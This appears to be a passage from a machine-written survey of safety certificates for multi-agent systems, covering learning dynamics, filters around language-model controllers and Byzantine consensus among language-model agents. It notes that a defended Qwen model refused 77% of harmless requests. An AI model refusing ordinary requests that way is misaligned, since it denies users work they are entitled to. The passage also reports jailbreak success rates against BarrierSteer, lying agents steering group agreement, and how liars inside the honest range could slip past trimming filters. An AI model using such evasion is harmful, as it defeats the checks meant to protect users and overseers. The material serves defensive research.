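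One example is a game with three players arranged in a circle, each with two options. Each player wants to choose differently from the next player, and at the only equilibrium every player picks each option with probability 1/2.

1. A small change to player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium, but only by changing player 1's probability, say from 0.50 to 0.52. A convergent rule must leave player 1 at rest at this new point.
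2. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed, and its rule ignores player 3's. Player 1 must therefore also stay at rest at that point in the original game, so it does nothing to correct its own deviation.
3. The same holds for the other two players. The matrix that describes small deviations therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues add up to zero. Stable convergence needs them all to have negative real parts, which is impossible.

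Under the theorem, uncoupled rules can still converge in two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, and they can converge to *correlated equilibria*, where players coordinate their choices. The theorem doesn't apply when robots share their payoffs, as robots from one company can, so it matters more for robots from competing companies.

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) drop the restriction on information. They allow any continuous, deterministic rule that stays put at every equilibrium, in continuous or discrete time. They define convergence as the existence of a continuous Lyapunov function that falls everywhere except at equilibria and is constant on each connected set of them. They give a two-player game, with three options for each player, in which no such rule meets this definition. The game's equilibria form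 a closed loop. If a Lyapunov function existed, the players' motion would squeeze the whole strategy space, which has no hole, into a thin band around the loop. No continuous motion can do this, because the band has a hole.

This rules out only a certificate of convergence. Milionis and colleagues discuss a disc in which every point moves straight up until it reaches the rim, yet no suitable Lyapunov function exists. V would need to have the same value all round the rim, but it would also have to fall as a point travels from near the bottom of the rim to the top. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the work, describes the possible failures, in which players cycle, settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium.

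The game is also *degenerate*, meaning that its loop of equilibria depends on exact coincidences between payoffs. For any non-degenerate game, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that converges by choosing one equilibrium and moving straight toward it. The distance to that equilibrium is the Lyapunov function, but someone must first compute the equilibrium, which is believed to be intractable in large games. Accepting approximate equilibria doesn't always help, because the impossibility also holds for a range of non-degenerate games if the rule must stay put at every approximate equilibrium. It does not extend to rules that use randomness.

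*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) proves that no efficiently computable learning rule that converges in all games can also have an efficiently computable Lyapunov function, unless two complexity classes, PPAD and CLS, are equal. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are, since equality would reduce finding an equilibrium to a search by successive improvements. The result concerns rules that work for all games, so a particular fleet may still have a simple certificate.

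Neither theorem rules out a proof that a fleet stays in bounds. The players in the continuous corridor game never converge, but they stay on the circle they start on. To certify safety, it is enough to show that every policy the agents might learn keeps the robots in the safe set.

### Learning inside a certificate

One approach is to let agents learn only policies that satisfy the certificate's condition. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) starts from a policy with a small certified region. The robot gathers data inside that region to improve its model of the dynamics, then looks for a policy that makes V fall over a larger region. The certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction, provided the model's error limits are correct.

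*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses a Lyapunov function to keep the average total cost of a run below a limit, and its method always returns a policy that meets that limit. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out that more common methods, which add a penalty for exceeding the limit, guarantee nothing about the policies they produce during training. But a limit on an average is weaker than a forward-invariant set, since a limit of 0.1 collisions per run allows a collision in every tenth run.

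Meng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, extend this approach to teams. Their function L estimates the future cost from the current state, d is the limit, and a new policy must satisfy

average next L ≤ L − α(L − d)

With d = 10 and α = 0.1, a state with L = 20 must lead to states whose average L is at most 19, while a state with L = 5 may lead to states whose average L is as high as 5.5. If h = d − L, this is a discrete barrier condition that must hold on average. The agents update in turn, each accounting for the earlier updates, because simultaneous updates can invalidate one another.

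In tests with up to 32 agents, including drones and vehicles at intersections, this method produced 95.5% fewer violations during training than MADDPG, a standard method without safety constraints, and 76.3% fewer than MACPO, which has them. Some violations remain because L is a learned estimate and the software enforces only a linear approximation of the condition. The theorem limits total violations to a multiple of the square root of the number of updates, so 100 times as many updates may bring 10 times as many violations.

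A stricter approach is to certify a range of policies in advance. Suppose the policy on the sloping road is u = −kx. The 0.82-metre strip is forward-invariant for every k above 2/3, so an engineer could certify all values from 0.7 to 1.3. If retraining produces k = 0.5, the software sets it to 0.7. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) does this for the weights of a neural network, and the guarantee holds whatever data or algorithm produced the update.

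Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply the method to reinforcement learning. Their verifier calculates with a range for each weight, much as the earlier verifiers did with ranges of positions. They trained an agent to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then retrained it on a lake with the holes elsewhere. After ordinary retraining, only 10% of runs on the first lake were safe, compared with 60% after retraining with a common method that discourages large changes to important weights. When retraining kept the weights within the certified range, every run on the first lake was safe, and the agent still mastered the second. However, the guarantee covers only the first lake, and the tests involved one agent on small grids.

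For a fleet, the small-gain condition could be used to set the ranges, because each row of the gain table concerns only one robot. If every robot keeps its Lyapunov function and learns only policies that satisfy its own row, the proof for the largest V holds at every step. The robots can then update at any time and in any order, because V never jumps. The verifier would still have to check each robot's whole range of policies against everything its neighbours might do.

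### A fixed filter around a changing policy

The other approach leaves learning unrestricted and puts a fixed safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter's proof still holds after retraining, as long as the filtered actions remain regular enough.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops this idea for teams. A certified contract specifies which actions the agents may take in each state, and any policy that uses only those actions is safe, however the agents learned it. A contract may also exclude good policies, so the method searches a library of certified contracts. If any contract in the library permits the best safe policy, searching over both contracts and policies finds a policy that performs equally well.

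Anisimov and colleagues object that a filter can hide the fact that a policy has become less safe. If a filter overrides 1% of a robot's actions before retraining and 30% afterwards, the robot may still have no collisions, but it now depends far more on the filter's model of its brakes and sensors. Recording how often the filter intervenes would reveal the change.

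## Language models behind a certified controller or filter

The proof for a fixed filter still holds when the policy behind it changes, even if the new policy is a language model. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey language models in vehicles, power grids, communication networks and robot teams. They find that a slow language model usually sets goals, limits or links, while a fast conventional controller moves the machines. The controller can be certified even though the language model is not.

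The model outputs a list of settings, θ, which might contain waypoints, a speed limit or the weight each robot gives each neighbour. The model updates θ every few seconds or minutes. Between updates, the controller keeps using the last θ and corrects the robots' motion many times a second.

Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as the model controls the robot more directly. The guarantees are strongest when the model works offline and software checks its output before use, as with the barrier functions in *BarrierBench* and *LLM2Cert*. Guarantees are weakest for models that output robot actions directly, such as Google's RT-2, which has essentially no formal guarantee.

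### Familiar faults

Du and Chan match each weakness of a language model to a fault that engineers already know from control over unreliable networks:

| Language model | Network fault | Existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | Delay | Lyapunov proofs for delayed systems |
| Failed call | Lost packet | Models of random packet loss |
| Output in tokens | Quantisation (rounding to a fixed set of values) | Bounds on rounding error |
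| False output | Bounded disturbance | Input-to-state stability |

*SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) simulates drones that fly to waypoints chosen by a language model. Planning took 34 seconds on average for 3 drones and about 50 seconds for 30, and some calls took more than 100 seconds. In the consensus protocol, the three robots on a line could tolerate a delay of only 0.52 seconds. To tolerate 34 seconds, they would have to respond about 65 times less strongly to every gap. *SkySim* therefore uses a separate controller to steer the drones 20 times a second while the model plans.

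If a call to the language model fails, the drones keep following their previous command. This is harmless if they are hovering in formation. But if the command was to hover over a car's last known position, and the car drives on at 10 metres per second, the drones will be half a kilometre behind after 50 seconds without a new command.

Rounding matters least, because a model that gives coordinates in metres to one decimal place adds an error of at most 5 centimetres to each coordinate. False output is much harder to fit into the table.

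### A template for stability proofs

Du and Chan write the controller settings chosen by the model as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal choice and δ is the error. If the controller has Lipschitz constant L with respect to its settings, the error changes its action by at most L|δ| and acts like an external disturbance. If the loop is input-to-state stable under the ideal settings, and δ stays within some limit with high probability, the state should stay within a bound that depends on that limit and on the time between calls to the model. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each system needs its own proof that the conditions hold.

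The vehicle on the road shows why the first condition matters. Suppose a language model supplies the sideways target r, and the vehicle steers by u = −(x − r). The correct target is the middle of the road. If the target is off by 40 centimetres, the vehicle on a level road ends up 40 centimetres from the middle. On the sloping road, the same error acts like the crosswind of 0.4 metres per second that pushes the vehicle off the road.

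Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UAVGENT*, prove a bound of this kind for a drone formation. A language model checks the formation at regular intervals and may issue new reference positions. Between checks, the drones follow a version of the consensus protocol. If E is the error in the drones' relative positions just after a check, then t seconds later the error is at most

e^(−λt) · E + (w/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

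Here w is an upper bound on the effect of wind and of a moving reference, and λ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of a matrix closely related to the graph Laplacian. Suppose λ is 1, w is 0.1 metres per second, and every check shifts the reference by 5 metres. The bound falls to about 10 centimetres before the next shift if checks are 10 seconds apart, but only to about 3 metres if they are 1 second apart. A supervisor that corrects too often can therefore keep the formation from settling, just as frequent policy updates can.

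The theorem requires the links to stay fixed between checks. It also bounds the drones' distance from the reference, whereas the user cares about the formation they asked for. To connect the two, Zhang and colleagues assume that the model's reference is never more than a set distance from the intended one. If the user tolerates an error of 50 centimetres and the reference may be off by 30, the controller can add at most 20 centimetres of error.

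Even conditional proofs are rare. Du and Chan report almost no Lyapunov or input-to-state stability analyses for systems with a language model in the loop. The gap is widest for multi-agent systems, which use language models heavily. A model may rearrange the links or roles in a team, but researchers almost never prove that the team still converges.

### Drones with a language model in charge

Tests support keeping the language model out of the fast control loop. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), another survey, finds that in the most successful formation systems, the model writes a lasting output, such as a program or a list of coordinates, and a conventional controller carries it out. In early systems where each robot had its own language model and there was no central planner, the robots could not reliably maintain their spacing. Some drifted towards the middle of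 the group when they should have stayed at its edge.

*SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to choreograph drones to music. A plan counted as unusable if its format was wrong or it sent two drones to the same place. When the model wrote coordinates for each drone, about half its plans were usable for 10 drones, fewer than 20% for 50, and eventually none as the number of drones grew. When it chose from 12 ready-made movements, such as a spiral or a wave, and could correct its mistakes, 85% to 100% were usable, even for 200 drones.

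A safety filter then turns each plan into flyable paths. Each drone looks a short way ahead, accounts for its neighbours' predicted paths, and stays as close to the plan as it can without colliding. The filter prevented collisions in simulations of up to 200 drones, and the team flew up to 20 real ones. But the filter's optimisation problem is non-convex, and Schuck and colleagues warn that the filter may fail to find a solution if the plan is bad enough. For the real flights, they computed the paths in advance, partly to make sure the filter had found a solution.

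*SkySim* uses a simpler filter, which pulls each drone towards its waypoint at 1 metre per second for every metre of distance and pushes it away from any drone closer than 80 centimetres. In tests with up to 30 drones, the spacing sometimes fell below 80 centimetres but no drones touched. The filter does not guarantee safety, although Du and Chan count both systems as examples of the only multi-agent pattern with a real safety guarantee today. The push from one neighbour never exceeds 1.6 metres per second. If two drones meet exactly head-on and each has its waypoint 2 metres beyond the other, the pull is stronger than the push at every distance, and the formula drives them into each other.

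### Is a false output a bounded disturbance?

Du and Chan accept that the last row of their table is the weak one. A language model can assign wrong answers probabilities as high as those it assigns right ones, so the probabilities do not measure its error rate. They write that the error "is not yet a bounded disturbance". The premise has at least three problems.

The first is that a small change in the settings can have a large effect. If the model drops one of the two links in the line of three robots, only one weight changes from 1 to 0, but λ₂ falls to 0 and the team no longer agrees. For some settings, the size of a change has no meaning. If mode 3 means "return to base" and mode 4 means "land immediately", the difference of 1 does not measure how far apart the outcomes are, so the Lipschitz condition is no use.

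A wrong goal can also satisfy every physical bound. Suppose a model sends a team of delivery robots to the wrong hospital ward. The robots keep their required distances, obey the speed limit and converge on the commanded destination, as the controller's proof guarantees. The size of the building bounds the error in the goal, but that bound is too loose to ensure that the medicine reaches the right ward.

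The third problem is that rare errors add up. The template allows the error to exceed its limit occasionally. If this happens in 0.1% of calls and 100 agents each make one call a minute, an average of six of their 6,000 calls an hour will fail. If failures are independent, the chance of an hour without a failure is 0.999^6000, or 0.25%. To raise that chance to 99%, the failure rate would have to be about one in 600,000 calls. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 1.8 million test calls without a failure.

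One bad call need not cause an accident, because a stable loop recovers once a correct call arrives. For the vehicle on the sloping road, the correct call may come too late. With its target 40 centimetres off, the vehicle drifts from the middle to the one-metre point, beyond which it cannot return, in less than 20 seconds, and the next call may be a minute away.

Agents that run the same model are also likely to fail together. If all 100 always failed in the same minutes, the chance of an hour without failure would rise to 94%, but any failure would leave no working agents to compensate.

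### What a filter can and cannot catch

The best reply is that safety does not require a bound on the model's error, because a filter checks the action itself. It limits the physical effect of a false output, a failed call or a malicious instruction in the same way. On the sloping road, a filter with strong enough steering would keep the vehicle in its strip whatever target the model chose. Whether the fleet does its job still depends on the model being right.

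This reply works if the model cannot change the filter. But the arrangement Du and Chan describe often lets the model set constraints. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, go further by having a language model write the safe set from a user's instructions. A fast controller then keeps the estimated chance of staying in that set above a chosen level, such as 90%. They tested this method on a simulated car that has to stay in its lane on an icy road.

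In one test, users wrongly told the system that the road was dry. The three language models started with average friction estimates between 0.82 and 0.90, when the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. Measurements soon corrected the estimate to about 0.35, and between 94% and 100% of runs stayed safe. No sensor could correct a mistake in the safe set. The experiments allowed the car to stray 3, 5 or 10 metres from the centre line. If a user wanted 3 metres and the model wrote 10, the controller would enforce the 10-metre limit.

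An engineer can reduce this risk by fixing an outer safe set that the model may tighten but never loosen. Tightening also needs a check, because if the model adds a no-fly zone around a drone already in the air, that drone is immediately outside its safe set.

### When the output is text or code

For agents that act through software, some safe sets are easy to write down. If a fleet has a budget, the safe set is h ≥ 0, where h is the money left. A filter that checks purchases one at a time and blocks any that cost more than h will keep h from becoming negative, whatever the agents write to one another. If the filter instead checked two £50 purchases at the same time with £60 left, both would pass and the fleet would end up £40 over budget.

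Rules about the order of actions, such as "never issue a refund before checking the order", can work in the same way. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules with a logic solver and complied with them perfectly on retail and airline benchmarks. But no solver can check whether a paragraph is misleading or dangerous until someone defines those words as a condition on the text.

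In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn the condition from examples. Their method, BarrierSteer, works on a language model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for each token. They run the model on questions and answers labelled safe or unsafe and collect the hidden states. They train a small neural network b to output non-negative values on states from safe answers and negative values on states from unsafe ones. Every token takes the label of its whole answer, so a harmless "Sure, here is" at the start of a dangerous reply counts as unsafe.

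While the model writes, BarrierSteer treats the change in hidden state from one token to the next as a velocity. If the state looks unsafe, it applies the usual safety filter, with that velocity as the proposed action and b as the barrier function. A parameter α sets the strength of the correction, and the model continues from the corrected hidden state. BarrierSteer can merge several barriers, such as one for violence and one for privacy, into a smooth approximation of their minimum. A formula then gives the correction, which adds only 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token.

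Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the barrier condition and that the learned safe set is locally forward-invariant. The proof assumes that the software can move the hidden state freely and that one token is a short step. But the model generates a token after each correction, and the next hidden state depends on that token. The learned barrier is only a candidate certificate. A hidden state in Llama2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so verifying the barrier would be far beyond the methods that needed 36 minutes for four state variables. Even a verified barrier would only separate labelled examples, and Tran and colleagues say they offer no worst-case guarantee for the text.

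The measured results are better than the theory would lead one to expect. These are the shares of attacks that drew a harmful answer, and scores on a test of school mathematics, before and after adding BarrierSteer:

| Model | Nine known attacks | Adaptive attack | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 74% → 74% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 64% → 63% |
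| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 21% → 21% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 25% → 13% |

The training data included the nine known attacks, though the tests used them to request different harmful behaviours. The adaptive attack was new and targeted the defended model, so it is closer to what a determined attacker would do. On average, more than half of its attempts on Gemma still succeeded. Raising α to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen to about 3%, but Qwen then refused 77% of harmless requests in a test of over-caution, up from 28% without BarrierSteer. All four models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and Tran and colleagues leave frontier models to future work.

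### The dispute over formal guarantees for AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general. Safety-critical AI would come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a robot team, these correspond to the dynamics, the safe set and the software that checks a barrier function. The guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

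Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures. Developers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years and better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson objected that a proof applies to a mathematical model, and that much of the world is too complicated to model well enough. An engineer can measure the error in a model of a robot's brakes and add a margin, but nobody knows how to bound the error of a model that predicts how a million readers will react to a message.

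Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this objection in the original proposal. They allow for many world models at once, and ask that each cover every relevant effect and err on the side of caution. But if a world model allows that any message might lead some reader to cause harm, only an agent that sends no messages can be proven to cause no such harm. The objection is therefore strongest for open-ended work with people and much weaker for machines in a known setting.

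Bensalem and colleagues offer a narrower guarantee, which covers one agent under stated conditions. They accept that deterministic guarantees from formal models weaken in the real world, so they aim for probabilistic ones. Each of three layers runs a different check once the information it needs is available. For a care robot asked to visit three residents, the first layer checks the plan against the user's request and the rules, and would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The second checks current conditions and blocks a visit to a room that is closed for a medical procedure. The third uses barrier functions and other monitors while the robot moves.

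Each layer relies on the one before it and promises its own part with some probability. If the three probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three promises hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

whether or not the failures are independent. With 99.9% for each layer, the total is at least 99.7%. If that figure is exact and tasks fail independently, a fleet has an even chance of at least one failure after about 230 tasks.

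The first layer looks for wrong goals that a motion filter would let through. But its probability is the hardest to establish, because each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, and standard statistical bounds assume independent trials. The estimates also become invalid whenever someone replaces the language model. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees to weaken gradually as conditions depart from the assumptions. This requires a measure of distance between behaviours, and they note that none exists yet for the meanings that language models handle.

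Their framework covers only one agent. In a group, messages from peers can mislead an agent even if no single message is malicious. Bensalem and colleagues propose another layer that would trace each instruction back to an authorised person. But a group can go wrong even when every instruction is authorised, if one agent passes on a mistake.

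## Consensus theory tested on groups of language-model agents

When one agent passes on a mistake, the damage depends on how the other agents respond. For robots that average their neighbours' values, the shrinking-range argument proves a limit on that response. Language-model agents don't follow an averaging formula, but researchers can ask a group of them to agree on a number, or score their messages on a scale, and compare the results with the predictions of consensus theory.

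### Agreement among agents that may lie

A *Byzantine agent* may send any values, including different values to different agents. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. One defence is a *trimming filter*. If at most B agents are Byzantine, each honest agent takes all the values it has, including its own, discards the B highest and the B lowest, and averages the rest.

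For example, suppose seven agents report 0, 20, 22, 23, 25, 26 and 50, and the agents at 0 and 50 are lying. Each honest agent discards 0, 20, 26 and 50 and averages 22, 23 and 25, which gives 23.3. The filter discards two honest values, but it works without identifying the liars. If both liars had reported 50, a plain average would have been 30.9, higher than any honest value. The filter would have left 23, 25 and 26.

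The surviving values lie within the range of the honest ones. If a surviving value were higher than every honest value, it and the B discarded values at or above it would all come from liars, making B + 1 liars when there are at most B. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the shrinking-range argument works again.

The filter also needs enough honest agents. Suppose there are only six agents, including two liars. Two honest agents hold 20 and the other two hold 26. The liars report 20 to the first pair and 26 to the second. Each agent in the first pair has four 20s and two 26s, and trimming removes the 26s. The second pair keeps only 26s in the same way, so no honest agent changes its value. With a fifth honest agent at 26, the first pair's trimmed lists would contain a 26, and the two sides would start to converge.

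When every agent can message every other, an algorithm that guarantees agreement exists exactly when

N ≥ 3B + 1

where N is the total number of agents. Fewer than a third of them may lie. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate this condition along with one for networks with missing links. In such a network, trimming can fail if there are two groups whose members each hear from at most B honest agents outside their own group. If one group holds 20 and the other 26, every agent discards the honest values from outside, and the groups never meet.

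### Fifteen agents choose a number

Anand and Pappas tested whether language-model agents reach the agreement that is possible under this theory. They asked 15 honest agents, all running on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to agree on an integer from 0 to 50. In each round, each agent saw the previous round's proposals and made a new one. The honest agents were prompted to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. The liars ran on the same model and were instructed to push the number either high or low and split the honest agents. A trial succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number in the last round.

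With 15 honest agents, the theory allows up to seven liars. The groups often failed with far fewer, and sometimes with none. These are the success rates over ten trials at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is):

| Temperature | No liars | Two liars | Two liars, with filter | Four liars | Four liars, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
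| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With six liars, no group agreed, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. In the main experiment, which ran 30 trials per setting, the filter raised the success rate to about 100%.

The failures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable rule exists, but they show that the agents were far from following one. Each agent, honest or not, sent the same value to everyone, so all the honest agents had the same list of numbers. If each had taken the median of that list, they would have agreed after one round, whatever the dishonest agents reported.

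The filter kept working even with more than seven liars, the limit beyond which any algorithm can be defeated by some strategy. These liars were easy to stop because they pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. They didn't know that the filter existed. Anand and Pappas note that liars who stayed inside the honest range could get past it.

Part of the filter's benefit is probably unrelated to lying. When Anand and Pappas set the filter to discard six values at each end, the success rate with no liars rose from 60% to 100%. Fifteen random numbers between 0 and 50 typically span about 44, but the three that remain after filtering typically span about 6, so the model has much less disagreement to resolve. This setting also worked with two and four liars, which is useful because an engineer rarely knows more than an upper limit on the number of liars.

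The filter made less difference in a second network with some links missing. In theory, trimming could cope with up to four liars there. With four or fewer, the groups usually agreed without the filter, and with more than four they agreed less often.

The evidence is limited. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and 30 in 30 with one as low as 89%. The model is also tiny by late-2026 standards. The classical proof doesn't cover the filtered groups, because it assumes each agent averages the surviving values by a fixed rule, whereas a language model that reads 22, 23 and 25 might answer 40. An engineer could restore the proof by letting the model choose only the weights of the average, but the model would then contribute little.

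*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests a harder version of the task. The agents had to settle on one of their starting values, and two-thirds of them had to vote to stop within 50 rounds. In 600 runs without liars, 41.6% succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Merely mentioning that liars might be present cut the success rate of the larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 75.4% to 59.1%.

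When Berdoz and colleagues added agents that actually lied, most failed runs timed out, and the honest agents seldom settled on a wrong value. Timing out is a failure of liveness, not safety, so it matters less if the aim is to keep values in bounds and more if the group has to agree before it can stop a machine. In the runs without liars, the larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 67.4% of the time and Qwen3-8B 15.8%. Frontier models may therefore do much better, but neither study tested one.

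### Answers that cannot be sorted

A trimming filter needs values that can be ranked from lowest to highest, and most text answers can't be. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, instead weight each agent's answer by a measure of confidence. They report high accuracy with six out of seven agents (85.7%) faulty, far beyond the classical limit. That limit applies when an agent can judge a value only by comparing it with other values, but an agent that receives the answer to a mathematics problem can also check the working.

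Confidence is a weak basis for trust, however, if agents can lie about it. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues propose that each agent evaluate the answers it receives, discard those it finds unreliable, and then revise its own. In one test, four GPT-5.6-sol agents that had solved every problem in a competition set exchanged answers with three lying agents that claimed full confidence. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% with confidence weighting, but only to 93% with the new method.

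Lee and colleagues also give a condition for networks with missing links. If up to F of an agent's neighbours may be liars, at least one of any two separate groups must contain an agent that hears from at least F + 1 agents outside its group. At least one of those outsiders is honest, so a good answer can always reach the group, though the condition does not guarantee that the agent will recognise it as good.

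### Converging at the predicted speed to the wrong place

Consensus theory predicts both how fast a group agrees and what it agrees on. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested both predictions in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, using 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that debated topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Each agent started out for, against or neutral on the topic and read only its neighbours' messages. In the prompts, the researchers told each agent how much weight to give its own view and how much to give its neighbours'. A separate model scored every message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

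The prediction about speed held. If the agents followed their weights exactly, disagreement would shrink at a rate set by λ, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. It would halve every

ln 2/(−ln |λ|) rounds

which is 3.1 rounds if λ is 0.8 and 6.6 rounds if λ is 0.9. The measured times closely followed this formula. Agreement was never perfect, and the final scores had an average standard deviation of 0.083. When the prompts described agents as self-confident or open-minded but gave no number for the weight of their own view, the figure was 0.165.

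The theory wrongly predicted that each group would end at a weighted average of its starting opinions. Final opinions typically differed from that average by 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1. When Yazici and colleagues sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the theory predicted the right category 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin often turned against it, and groups debating veganism leaned towards it whatever their starting opinions.

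A small shared bias could explain both results. Suppose that in each round, every agent takes the weighted average and then moves 2% of the way towards the model's own opinion of the topic. If λ is 0.8, disagreement halves every 2.8 rounds instead of 3.1, a difference that would be hard to notice. But after 80 rounds, the starting opinions have lost 80% of their influence. A certificate that covers only disagreement doesn't limit where the group ends up, just as a robot formation can hold its shape while drifting.

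Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, fit a model of this kind. Each agent has a hidden *anchor*, b, that keeps pulling on its opinion x, while its neighbour holds opinion y:

next x = x + α(y − x) + β(b − x)

Three agents discussed medical cases and stated how confident they were in each diagnosis. In many runs, their confidence in the correct disease rose above the highest level that any of them had started with. Plain averaging cannot produce this rise, but adding an anchor can. For example, if the neighbour's weight α is 0.3 and the anchor's weight β is 0.34, an agent at 50% with a neighbour at 40% and an anchor at 80% moves to about 57%.

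The range of starting opinions is then no longer forward-invariant. But if α + β is at most 1, the next opinion is a weighted average of x, y and b, so a wider range that includes all the anchors is forward-invariant. An engineer would have to know the anchors to use that range. For Llama-3.1-70B, anchors estimated from some runs explained 44% of the variation in another run's steps, compared with about 5% for plain averaging. For Qwen3-32B, the estimated anchors did about as well as plain averaging, and for gpt-oss-20b they made the predictions much worse.

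*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) finds that a different classical model fits groups of language-model agents well. In this model, each agent keeps returning part of the way to its starting opinion. The model would rule out both the rise above the starting range and the groups whose final opinions don't depend on their starting ones, so the right model seems to depend on the task and the language model.

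The paper uses its model to show how a single adversary can take over the consensus. Suppose an honest agent starts at 0 and, in every round, averages its opinion equally with that of an adversary that always says 1. If the honest agent then moves 20% of the way back to its starting opinion each round, it settles at 0.67. Without that return, it would end at 1. This stubbornness gives some protection, but it also stops honest agents with different starting opinions from fully agreeing.

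Some groups include critics, whose job is to disagree. *Graph-theoretic Agreement Framework for Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Javed, 2026) represents criticism as a link with a negative weight. A loop with an even number of negative links is *balanced*, and its agents can settle into two opposed camps. With an odd number, no set of opinions satisfies every link. For example, suppose a helper copies the critic's last score and the critic takes the opposite of the helper's. If both start at 1, their scores (helper first) cycle through (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). If each agent instead averaged its own last score with the score it would have taken, both scores would fade to zero, leaving the pair undecided.

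Javed shows how unbalanced loops can produce lasting oscillations, and proves that hidden system prompts can also disrupt agreement. As a remedy, Javed proposes allowing only networks in which every loop of four or more agents has a shortcut, a condition that software can check quickly. The proofs treat the model's preference between answers as a value in a linear network, so they rely on the kind of fit that varied widely between models in Pokharel and Dantu's data.

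### Corrections that arrive late

A fact-checking agent needs time to find evidence, and the group moves on while it looks. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, works out when such checking makes errors grow. In the simplest case, if e is the error in a belief and the checker works from information δ rounds old,

next e = e − β · (e from δ rounds ago)

The *dose* β is the share of the old error that each correction removes. The error dies out if β is positive and below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)):

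| Delay in rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe dose | 2 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.285 | 0.149 |

Suppose an estimate has been 10 units too high for a while and the delay is two rounds. With a dose of 0.7, the error swings to −13.1, then to 15.6, and the swings keep growing. With a dose of 0.5, it swings to −7.5, then to 5.6, and shrinks toward zero. Itkin describes the limit as a discrete version of the classical delay limit for robots. If the agents also receive one another's messages δ rounds late, the same limit applies to the combined strength of checking and discussion.

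The threshold is exact for this equation, but there is little evidence that real fact-checking follows the equation. In one experiment, ordinary code calculated the corrections and the agents were prompted to follow them, so the agents passed on instability that the code had created. With a dose of 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, Qwen3.6-35B's estimates swung to both sides of the true value in 96% of runs, and in none without a delay.

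In a more realistic experiment with 400 factual questions, a language model did the checking. The delay had no clear effect on how much the group's errors fluctuated, partly because the agents often declined to answer. The first version of the paper, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), concluded that checking against facts eliminates the oscillations. Itkin dropped that conclusion in the September 2026 revision, which shows that errors can still oscillate if something keeps introducing new ones.

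### Two runs, two decisions

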